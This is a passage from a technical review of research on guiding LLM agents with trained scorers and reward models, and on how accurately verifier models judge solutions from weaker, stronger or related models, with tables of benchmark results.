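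By this estimate, the gain of 0.31 on WebShop is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The lead of 0.08 over ETO, the best of the three fine-tuning methods, is between one and two standard errors, which is weak evidence that guidance was better. The lead is also 0.08 on HotPotQA, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

If the unguided agent had a 20% chance on every HotPotQA question, five independent attempts would include a correct answer 67% of the time. Its actual best-of-5 score was 34%, so it must fail repeatedly on many of the same questions. Without seeing the true reward, the guided agent roughly matched the best-of-5 score on HotPotQA and exceeded it on WebShop. Choosing among five candidates at every step can produce sequences of good actions that rarely occur in five complete attempts.

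### Unequal sampling and unequal data

The guided agent had the advantage of more computation, since it sampled five actions per step and the fine-tuned agents sampled one. Storing the processed prompt can reduce the extra computation, but the agent still has to write five times as much text. Zhai and colleagues gave the unguided agent a comparable budget in the best-of-5 test, but did not do this for any fine-tuned agent.

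The scorer also had more detailed training data, because it learned from single steps while all three fine-tuning methods learned from complete attempts. Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a second scorer on pairs of complete attempts, the kind of data ETO uses. The table gives the guided agent's average reward on WebShop.

| Candidates per step | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
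| Scorer trained on single steps | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Scorer trained on complete attempts | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With five candidates, the agent scored 0.50 when guided by the scorer trained on complete attempts, slightly below the 0.53 from ETO fine-tuning. Guidance therefore had no measurable advantage over fine-tuning when both learned from the same kind of data, even with five times the sampling. It did require training a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters instead of 3.8 billion. The lead in the main comparison seems to come mostly from the step-level labels, which could also be used for fine-tuning.

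Extra candidates soon add little. Three candidates give about two-thirds of the gain from five, and going from five to seven requires 40% more sampling but adds only 0.02.

Zhai and colleagues did not fine-tune an agent on their step-level pairs, but IPR comes close to doing this. On WebShop, an agent built on Llama-2-7B scored 60.2 after imitating experts, 67.4 after ETO and 71.3 after IPR, which trains on both pairs of complete attempts and step-level pairs. Without the step-level pairs, IPR's score fell to 66.4. Step-level labels are therefore useful for fine-tuning too, and an agent trained this way needs only one sample per step when it is used. However, the labelling takes a lot of computation, and IPR took three times as long to train as ETO.

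Fine-tuning has also improved greatly since this comparison. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) compares recent reinforcement-learning methods on WebShop. An agent built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, smaller than Phi-3-mini, scored 40.1 with prompting alone, 73.8 after PPO and 88.8 after the newer GraphGPO. For the 7-billion-parameter version, GraphGPO raised the score from 46.2 to 90.2. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.61 from Zhai and colleagues, because the prompts, step limit and test tasks differ. But the score differences are large enough that their claim that training a scorer is more effective than fine-tuning should be read as applying only to the three methods they tried.

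Guidance did not clearly require less practice in the environment than fine-tuning either. The GraphGPO agents trained on 32,000 attempts (250 batches of 128). Zhai and colleagues' tree search over 1,824 WebShop training tasks could take up to 54,720 iterations, though early stopping reduces this number.

### Guiding an agent after fine-tuning it

A developer with access to the weights can both fine-tune the agent and guide it with an external model, a combination that Zhai and colleagues did not test. In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate experts, then used a separate Q-value model to guide it at each step. They also derived their labels from exploration trees, but valued each action by the best continuation found rather than the average. On 200 WebShop tasks, the imitation-trained agent scored 63.1 without guidance, 70.3 with guidance, and 67.4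 when trained further with ETO instead. Guidance had a larger lead over ETO on familiar ALFWorld chores, where it raised the score from 60.0 to 77.9, compared with 68.6 for ETO.

Guidance therefore still helps after imitation training. But Lin and colleagues did not test it on the ETO-trained agent, so it is unknown how much guidance would add after stronger fine-tuning.

*Agent Q* (2024) provides some evidence on this, though it used tree search on the site instead of step-level selection. Its base agent, already trained on shopping demonstrations, made a perfect purchase on 28.6% of 1,087 held-out WebShop tasks. Fine-tuning with preference learning raised this to about 40%, tree search without further training raised it to 48.4%, and the two together reached 50.5%. Search added about 20 points to the base agent but only about 10 to the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning added only 2.1 points to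 an agent that already used search, about one standard error. Search and fine-tuning evidently corrected many of the same mistakes on these tasks.

### The same scorer on stronger agents

For the transfer test, Zhai and colleagues kept the scorer trained on Phi-3-mini's attempts and changed only the agent.

| Agent | WebShop: unguided → guided | Gain | HotPotQA: unguided → guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
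| Phi-3-mini (source of the data) | 0.30 → 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 → 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.31 → 0.44 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.06 |

All six gains on the new agents are positive, so the scorer learned something that applies beyond the agent that supplied its data. Individually, only three gains are around two standard errors or more, namely both gains for GPT-4o-mini and the WebShop gain for Llama-3.1-8B. The two gains of 0.06 for GPT-4-turbo could easily be due to chance.

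One HotPotQA question asks when the season containing the *South Park* episode "The Death Camp of Tolerance" began airing. Without guidance, GPT-4o-mini searched for long phrases such as the episode title plus "episode air date". No page had such a name, and after several failed searches it guessed "2002", which scored zero. With guidance, it searched for the title alone, learned that the episode was in the sixth season, found that season's page and correctly answered March 6, 2002. A small model doesn't need to know anything about the programme to learn that short search terms work better on this task.

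On WebShop, a small scorer may help a larger agent because the agent does not use information already present in its internal activations. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three agents of 7 to 32 billion parameters at points where they could click on different products. They estimated each click's value from 40 continuations and compared clicks in pairs. The agents chose the better product only 49% to 55% of the time, close to chance, while a simple linear formula fitted to their activations picked it 80% to 84% of the time. In about 40% to 44% of cases, the formula was right and the agent was wrong. If the agents in the transfer test behave similarly, the scorer does not need more knowledge of shopping than they have, as long as it ranks products correctly more often than they choose correctly.

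### Why the guided agents finish close together

Without guidance, the four agents' WebShop scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.58. With it, they ranged from 0.60 to 0.64, too close to tell the agents apart with 100 tasks. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini did as well on WebShop as GPT-4-turbo once both had the scorer. Weaker agents gained more from guidance here, but Xia and colleagues found the opposite trend with AgentRM.

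Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to unfamiliar actions, because the scorer learned from Phi-3-mini and other agents write different reasoning and visit different pages. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. It compares scorers trained with DPO with conventional reward models, which output a score directly. Both were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the DPO scorers were 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. In the two-candidate model, however, a fall in accuracy from 83% to 76% would reduce the one-step gain by only about a fifth, while the observed gain fell by four-fifths between Phi-3-mini and GPT-4-turbo.

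More direct tests also suggest that unfamiliarity is a minor cause. Zhai and colleagues trained another HotPotQA scorer on GPT-4o-mini's own attempts. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 with it and 0.44 with the scorer trained on Phi-3-mini's attempts, a difference of two questions. (Their text gives 0.48 for the new scorer, but their table shows that this score also required a prompt telling the agent to review its earlier steps.) The IPR experiments included a similar test on WebShop, with a reward model trained on actions from Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. When agents were fine-tuned on step labels from this model's scores, Llama-3-8B, whose actions were not in the reward model's training data, beat ETO by 4.4 points, compared with 1.5 and 1.8 for the two Llama-2 agents.

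Stronger agents also have less room to improve, which explains part of the pattern. But the gains shrank faster than the remaining room. Guidance closed 44% of the distance to a perfect score for Phi-3-mini, 23% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for GPT-4o-mini and 14% for GPT-4-turbo. Scores well above 0.64 are also possible on this task. Human experts averaged 82.1 out of 100 in the tests by Yao and colleagues, and the best agents trained with reinforcement learning now score about 90.

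The two-candidate model roughly estimates the gains we would expect if the scorer were equally accurate for every agent. If we treat WebShop as five steps that must all succeed, and set $q = 0.8$, the model predicts a gain of 0.25 for an agent that starts at 0.30 and 0.20 for one that starts at 0.58. GPT-4-turbo actually gained 0.06, which would require a $q$ of about 0.6. The calculation ignores partial credit and uses two candidates rather than five, and with these standard errors the true gain could be well above 0.06. Still, the result suggests that the scorer corrected fewer of the stronger agent's mistakes. A lack of variety among the candidates could also explain the smaller gain.

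The convergence of the agents' scores on WebShop fits best with a limit set by the scorer. A results page lists only a few products, so different agents are likely to propose overlapping sets of clicks. If the scorer makes the final choice from similar options, all four agents will buy similar products and repeat the scorer's mistakes. On HotPotQA, the agent has more influence because it writes its own search terms and answers, and the guided scores still ranged from 0.35 to 0.50.

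*Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning* (2025) found a weaker version of the same pattern. It trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on attempts by Llama-3-70B, then used it to pick the best of up to 10 complete attempts for each of four agents.

| Agent | WebShop: greedy → guided | Familiar ScienceWorld tasks: greedy → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 50.4 → 62.0 | 57.2 → 57.3 |
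| Llama-8B | 57.7 → 59.3 | 29.9 → 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.2 → 54.4 | 21.1 → 24.5 |
| Phi-3.8B | 42.4 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 20.0 |

The range of WebShop scores halved, from about 20 points to 10, while the ScienceWorld range narrowed only from 48 to 37. This reward model chose among complete attempts, so it had less control over individual clicks than Zhai and colleagues' scorer, which may be why the scores converged less. Gains on WebShop again did not track familiarity with the training data. Llama-70B, the source of that data, gained 11.6 points, less than Mistral-7B's 17.2 but far more than Llama-8B's 1.6.

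Zhai and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train a scorer larger than 1.3 billion parameters. If the scorer is what limits performance on WebShop, a more accurate one should raise the scores of all four agents, including GPT-4-turbo.

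## AgentRM: one reward model guiding several agents on nine tasks

Zhai and colleagues used a scorer with 1.3 billion parameters and tested it only on the kind of task it had learned from. Xia and colleagues built AgentRM, a more general scorer with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on three tasks, tested it on those and six others, and used it to guide six agents with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In their experiments, stronger agents mostly gained more from guidance than weaker ones.

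### Fine-tuning the agent or the scorer on one task

The idea came from a preliminary experiment. The researchers started from the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained either the agent or a scorer on a single task, and measured how performance changed on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The first table gives the changes, in points, after the agent learned to imitate expert attempts.

| Agent fine-tuned on | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
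|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| ALFWorld | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| SciWorld | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |

In the other half of the experiment, the agent kept its original weights and made five complete attempts at each task, and the newly trained reward model picked one.

| Scorer trained on | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
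| ALFWorld | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| SciWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

On the task used for training, fine-tuning the agent raised scores by about 20 points on average and training the scorer raised them by about 10, although the scorer did better on WebShop. On the other tasks, the fine-tuned agents lost 33 points on average, nearly their entire original score, while the scorers gained 4. The ALFWorld figures are consistent with the agent completing 47 of the 134 test chores originally, one after fine-tuning on WebShop, and none after fine-tuning on SciWorld.

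Part of this contrast follows from the design. The agent's weights never change, so it cannot forget the commands of another environment. Even if the reward model were useless, the result would be a random pick from the agent's ordinary attempts.

The scorer's gains are also hard to interpret, because Xia and colleagues call them improvements from fine-tuning but give no starting scores. If the gains were measured from the greedy agent's score, the scorer trained only on WebShop would have raised it to about 65 on SciWorld, whereas their final scorer, trained on all three tasks, reached only 50. The numbers fit better if the gains were measured from the score with an untrained model judging the same five attempts, which was 29 on SciWorld. In that case, the table shows that training on one task can make a model a better judge of another, but it doesn't always show that the guided agent beats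 the greedy one on that other task.

Reinforcement learning seems to do much less damage to other tasks than imitation did here. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used the same three environments and a Llama-3.1-8B agent that had first trained briefly on examples from all of them. On average, reinforcement learning on one environment raised the success rate there by 36.5 points and lowered it on the other two by 4.9. Training on ALFWorld, for instance, raised the agent's score there by 60.6 points, while its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 30.5 and its SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0. The initial examples helped limit the losses. Without them, training on WebShop cut the agent's ALFWorld score from 25.8 to 10.8.

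Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, even found that reinforcement learning improved scores on unfamiliar environments, though not in every case. The average gain was 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter agent and 3.4 for a 7-billion one. But after training on BabyAI, a grid world that lists the valid actions at every step, the larger agent fell from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop. Xi and colleagues think it had come to depend on the list. Reinforcement learning gained far more on the training task than any scorer in the table above, raising the larger agent's score from 28.6 to 86.5 on WebShop and from 26.6 to 92.0 on ALFWorld.

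### Why a scorer may generalise better

Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model learns to produce. Imitation raises the probability of the exact words in the recorded actions and lowers that of other words, including commands that would be valid in other environments. They saw an agent trained on SciWorld overfit to that environment's commands and do worse in BabyAI. A reward model trained by regression learns to predict a number for each situation, and that objective does not make unfamiliar commands less likely.

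Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) support part of this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared two kinds of scorer built from the same language models with the same data and training loss. One computes its score from the model's internal representation of the text, and the other uses the log-ratio of word probabilities. They showed mathematically that raising a log-ratio score for one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it, because the paraphrase uses different words. In their experiments, log-ratio scorers usually ranked paraphrased and translated answers less accurately. An agent trained by imitation also learns through word probabilities, so it plausibly has the same weakness. However, the log-ratio scorers did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so dependence on wording can't be the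 only reason some scorers fail on new tasks.

To test whether agents depended on the exact wording of ALFWorld's commands, Xia and colleagues reworded them in four ways, for example by changing "go to" to "move to" or "take X from Y" to "from Y take X". Two agents trained on ALFWorld data did much worse, with AgentGym's success rate falling from 61.9% to an average of 37.5% and Agent-FLAN's from 67.2% to 38.2%. The success rate of the guided agent, whose own weights had never been trained on ALFWorld, fell only from 54.5% to 51.3%.

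This is good evidence that the two fine-tuned agents had memorised commands. It is weaker evidence about the scorer, since an agent without ALFWorld training has not memorised its commands, and the researchers give no unguided score under the new wordings. Fine-tuning doesn't always make an agent fragile. AgentRefine, fine-tuned on varied synthetic environments, rose from 44.8% to 50.4%.

The scorer relies mainly on the text of the actions. Removing either the agent's reasoning or the environment's observations from its input lowered the guided agent's average score over the nine tasks by less than half a point, and removing both lowered it from 61.5 to 58.3. Since the scorer does not ignore the wording of commands, if it copes well with new wordings, it must do so by representing similar commands similarly.

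### Three scorers on nine tasks

For the main experiments, Xia and colleagues trained a value scorer on tree-search labels. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a quarter of the expert attempts, so that it could explore competently. This agent then ran a tree search like the one Zhai and colleagues used, with 40 iterations for each of the remaining training tasks. The search gave each state an average reward $V(s)$ as its label, and the researchers discarded states with fewer than three visits. The scorer is another copy of Llama-3-8B with an output layer that gives a single number $\hat V(s)$, and training minimises the average of

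$$\left(\hat V(s)-V(s)\right)^2.$$

AgentRM's reward model has to predict the expected reward, whereas Zhai and colleagues' scorer only had to rank two actions. Predicting the reward makes AgentRM's scores comparable across states, so they can be used in beam search.

The second scorer needs no step labels. The exploring agent made 16 complete attempts at each training task, and the researchers fitted the log-ratio of each attempt's probabilities, multiplied by 0.05, to its final reward. The log-ratio of a single action is then used as its step score. The third scorer is Llama-3-8B, used as a judge without training for the task. It reads all five attempts and names the best instead of rating each separately, because several might get the same rating.

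Each scorer chose among five complete attempts by the original Llama-3-8B agent. Only the first three tasks in the table were in the scorers' training data. The averages weight each task by the size of its test set.

| Task (number of tests) | Greedy agent | Value scorer | Log-ratio scorer | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (200) | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld (134) | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
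| SciWorld (90) | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI, grid world (112) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho, text adventures (20) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL, planning puzzles (60) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze (25) | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery, looking up data (60) | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| ToolOperation, to-do lists and sheets (40) | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
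| Average | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

The value scorer raised the average by 8.8 points, with gains on eight of the nine tasks. When tasks are weighted by test-set size, the gain was about 10 points on the six unfamiliar tasks and 8 on the three familiar ones, so the scorer also helps on tasks it wasn't trained on. However, some of the individual gains are based on few tests; the 28-point gain on Maze amounts to solving seven more mazes.

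The untrained judge lowered the average by 0.6 points. Xia and colleagues also tested it on pairs of states that differed clearly in progress. It picked the better state 81% of the time on ToolQuery, but only 46% on Jericho and 42% on ToolOperation, where guessing would give 50%. The value scorer was more accurate than the judge on four of the six unfamiliar tasks, and reached 95% on Maze. It was less accurate on ToolQuery and PDDL. On ToolQuery, the agent also scored higher when guided by the judge, and PDDL was the only task where the value scorer's guidance lowered the agent's score.

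The losses probably have another cause besides poor scoring. All three scorers did badly on PDDL, and two of them lost more than 13 points on SciWorld, perhaps because sampled attempts at these tasks are worse on average than greedy ones. If so, the value scorer selected attempts on SciWorld better than the 1.6 points suggest.

The value scorer outperformed the log-ratio scorer, which fits the results of Razin and colleagues, but the two also learned from different labels. The value scorer learned from an estimated value for each of up to 353,000 states, while the log-ratio scorer learned only from the final rewards of complete attempts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the scoring method.

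The value scorer's average rose further, to 63.3, with beam search instead of best-of-5 and both widths set to 5. Xia and colleagues say in their abstract that this beats the best general-purpose fine-tuned agent by 4 points, which is consistent with a comparison to AgentGym's 59.3. But their table also includes ATLAS, which averaged 64.9. ATLAS had trained on seven of the nine tasks. On the other two, Jericho and PDDL, it scored 18.2 and 15.8, below the untuned agent. Fine-tuning on many tasks can therefore give a higher average than guidance, as long as the training set includes the tasks people will use the agent for.

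The value scorer's help does not extend to mathematics. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 81.1% to 79.1% and raised it on 500 harder problems from 48.4% to 49.2%. Choosing randomly among the sampled answers could produce similarly small changes, though Xia and colleagues take them as a sign that the scorer has acquired general reasoning abilities.

### Guiding an agent that has already been fine-tuned

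The agent that Xia and colleagues fine-tuned for exploration had learned all three training tasks by imitation. Guidance improved it further on each.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent, greedy | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Best of 5, untrained judge | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| Best of 5, log-ratio scorer | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Best of 5, value scorer | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
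| Beam search, value scorer | 75.3 | 96.3 | 82.6 |

The ALFWorld and SciWorld tests here are different versions from those in the nine-task comparison. On ALFWorld, best-of-5 with the value scorer raised the number of completed chores from 96 to 127 of 134. Having five attempts to choose from does not by itself explain the gain, because the judge also chose among five and completed fewer chores than the greedy agent. But a successful attempt ends early, while a failed one usually runs to the step limit, so successes and failures on these chores may be unusually easy to tell apart once the attempts are finished.

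Both comparisons use the same WebShop test, so they show how fine-tuning and guidance combine. Fine-tuning alone added 3.6 points to the original agent's 57.8, best-of-5 with the value scorer added 4.6, and the two together added 13.2. In *Agent Q*, by contrast, the gains from search and fine-tuning largely overlapped. One possible reason is that AgentRM's labels came from the fine-tuned agent's attempts, which may make the scorer most accurate on that agent. With 200 tasks, though, the 5 points beyond the sum of the separate gains could be due to chance.

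Guidance also did better than most specialised fine-tuning. ETO reached 65.7, 73.4 and 62.5 on the three tasks, and StepAgent, a reinforcement-learning method, reached 67.6, 76.1 and 64.1. Both used Llama-3-8B and a single attempt per task. The abstract claims an 11.4-point lead over the best specialised agent, but that figure is less reliable because it appears to compare beam search with QLASS, whose scores come from the older Llama-2.

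### The same scorer on weaker and stronger agents

To test transfer, the researchers applied the value scorer to five more agents without retraining it, again with five attempts each. One of these, AgentGen, is a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic tasks.

| Agent | Nine-task average: greedy → guided | Gain | WebShop gain | ALFWorld gain | SciWorld gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
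| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 2.9 | 11.1 | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 43.5 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AgentGen (8B) | 38.6 → 44.4 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 15.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 → 59.3 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7 → 61.5 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.4 → 74.9 | 12.6 | 6.1 | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The average score rose for all six agents. Llama-3-70B gained more than four times as many points as the 1-billion-parameter agent. It closed a third of its gap to a perfect score, while the smaller agent closed 3%. As percentages of each agent's greedy score, however, the gains are similar, between 14% and 20%. The 741 test tasks are too few to rank the four middle gains, which range from 5.9 to 8.8 points.

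Most of the difference in gains between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B comes from SciWorld. Without it, their weighted gains would be about 9.6 and 10.1 points. On SciWorld, the two agents had similar greedy scores, but the same scorer raised the smaller one only from 48.5 to 50.1 and the larger one from 51.1 to 78.8. The larger agent's five attempts must often have included one much better than its greedy attempt. Its greedy score may also have been unusually low, since it scored 77.1 without guidance on the other version of SciWorld.

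The greedy baseline can affect the measured gains, because each guided agent made five attempts and each unguided agent made one. The researchers don't report a score for picking one of the five at random. For Llama-3-8B, the untrained judge is a rough control, and the value scorer beat it by 9.4 points. The other agents have no such control, so some of Llama-3-70B's gain could come from sampling rather than the scorer.

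### Why the trend differs from the earlier experiment

In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, gains on WebShop shrank from 0.31 for the weakest agent to 0.06 for the strongest. AgentRM's results on WebShop are fairly similar. Its two smallest agents gained about 11 points and the others between 4 and 6. The strongest agents in the two experiments gained about the same amount from similar starting points. GPT-4-turbo rose from 0.58 to 0.64 in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, and Llama-3-70B rose from 63.4 to 69.5 in AgentRM's. AgentRM's average gains show the opposite trend because of other tasks, especially ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the two smallest agents gained almost nothing or lost points.

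Those tasks are longer. Attempts average 3 turns on WebShop, 6 on ALFWorld and 15 on SciWorld. As in the five-step calculation, a weak agent may rarely complete a long task well, which would often leave the scorer with no good attempt to choose.

Choosing among complete attempts makes this problem worse. Zhai and colleagues' scorer could reject a bad click before it spoiled the purchase, and it doubled the score of an agent that started at 0.30. AgentRM's scorer could judge only finished attempts, and on WebShop it raised the score of an agent that started at 22.1 by only half. The selection method probably explains only part of this difference, because the scorers also differed in size and training data, and Zhai and colleagues' scorer was trained on data from their weakest agent.

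A shared model family does not clearly explain AgentRM's larger gains for strong agents. Five of its six agents were Llama models, like the model that generated its training data, whereas Zhai and colleagues moved their scorer between models from three companies. But the sixth agent, Qwen2.5-14B, gained nearly as much as Llama-3-8B from almost the same starting score. It would have gained more if guidance had not cut its ToolQuery score from 80.0 to 48.3. A scorer can therefore seriously harm a new agent on one task even when it helps on average.

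The strong agents in one study also did not have much more room to improve. On WebShop, GPT-4-turbo could have gained another 42 points and Llama-3-70B another 37. With guidance, they gained 14% and 17% of those points, respectively.

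## Experiments that pair many verifiers with many models of different strength

The agent experiments so far have conflicting results on whether strong agents gain less from guidance, and each paired its scorer with only a few agents. Other researchers have varied model strength far more systematically, but on reasoning problems, where a model writes out a solution instead of acting in an environment. Their experiments show how accurately a scorer judges models of different strength. This accuracy is $q$ in the two-candidate model, and it largely determines whether a strong agent gains anything from guidance.

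### Fifteen models judge one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a generator, writing 64 solutions to every problem, and as a verifier. The verifier read a problem and a solution without seeing the correct answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

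The researchers report three measures:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects.
- The verification gain is the share of correct solutions among those the verifier accepts, minus the share among all 64. It is the benefit of picking at random from the accepted solutions.

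When the generator was stronger, verifiers accepted a slightly larger share of correct solutions and rejected a much smaller share of wrong ones. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The researchers calculated these rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the drop is not simply due to strong models failing on harder problems. The trend also held for two verifiers that reason at length before answering, for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and for two other verification prompts.

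One of their examples shows how this happens. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum of the two primes is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and answered 1. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the verifier, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 but was otherwise correct, and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution and repeated its false premise, although it had solved the same problem correctly when judging the weaker model.

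To check whether the example was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers. These errors were rarer in wrong solutions from stronger generators.

Verifiers also rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained such an error.

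### How undetected errors reduce the gain

Suppose a generator solves each problem with probability $p$, and a developer keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus $p$. Written out, this is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

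The denominator is the share of solutions the verifier accepts. The numerator has the same form as the gain per step in the two-candidate model, with one part for the generator and one for the scorer. If the verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, TPR and TNR add to 1, so the gain is zero.

The table uses the two TNRs measured for Qwen2.5-72B, together with invented values of $p$ and a TPR of 0.9 throughout.

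| $p$ | TNR | Accuracy after verification | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.738 | 0.238 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.918 | 0.118 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.813 | 0.013 |

A generator that already solves 80% of problems has less room to improve, so its gain would be only half as large even if the verifier detected its errors equally well. The lower TNR removes almost all of the remaining gain, because at a TNR of 0.17 the verifier accepts 89% of all solutions.

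The formula assumes that all problems are equally hard for the generator, and it can overstate the gain when they are not. For example, a generator might always solve an easy problem and never solve a hard one. If the verifier accepts every solution to the easy problem and half of those to the hard one, two-thirds of the accepted solutions are correct, so the formula gives a gain of 0.17. But resampling leaves the generator's accuracy at 0.5. When Lu and colleagues tested resampling up to ten times with 144 pairs of models, their measure predicted fairly well which pairs would gain most. Zhou and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the gain for each problem separately.

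With GPT-4o as the verifier, generators of weak to medium strength gained the most. For a strong generator, the gain peaked at about 0.1 regardless of problem difficulty. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference for the strong generator, because both verifiers missed many of its errors. A larger verifier therefore may not help a strong generator, at least within this range of sizes.

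Verification can bring a weaker model close to a stronger one. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points ahead of Gemma2-9B before verification, but only 2.5 points ahead after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, a reduction of 75.7%. This comparison used only 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Across all the problems in a domain, verification reduced the gap between two models by a smaller amount, mostly 30% to 50%.

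On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B solved 93.8% alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its verifier, about the same as the 95.2% GPT-4o solved alone. Checking also took GPT-4o fewer tokens than solving, with an average of 193 per verdict and 482 per solution.

### Verifiers from the same model family

Lu and colleagues asked whether it matters how closely the verifier is related to the generator. They tested 37 models from seven families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Each verifier judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

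Verifiers produced the smallest gains when checking their own solutions, slightly larger gains when checking solutions from models in the same family, and the largest when checking solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. Training for reasoning increased the gains across families but made models accept more of their own mistakes.

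The researchers attribute this partly to similarity between the solver and the verifier. They converted solutions to numerical representations and measured how close two models' solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models that were more like them. Another explanation is that some models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

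However, the comparison does not separate the effect of model family from that of model strength. When a strong Qwen3 model verifies models from other families, most of them are weaker than it is, so their errors are easier to detect and they have more room to improve. This difference in strength could explain some of the advantage of cross-family verification.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two effects, though on questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. A statistical model adjusted for differences in how readily verifiers accept answers and how convincing each generator's mistakes are. Even so, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced that answer itself. A verifier that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between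 50% and 79% of its own. This shows that models have blind spots for their own mistakes, apart from any effect of strength.

Adding more judges does not easily remove these blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a finding that nine frontier models share so many mistakes that together they are worth about two independent votes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the problem by giving each wrong answer its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check, so it passes $k$ checks by the same verifier with probability $\alpha^k$. Ten checks almost always catch an error with $\alpha = 0.5$, but an error with $\alpha = 0.99$ passes all ten about 90% of the time.

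In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, gains were larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Scorers guiding models they were not trained on

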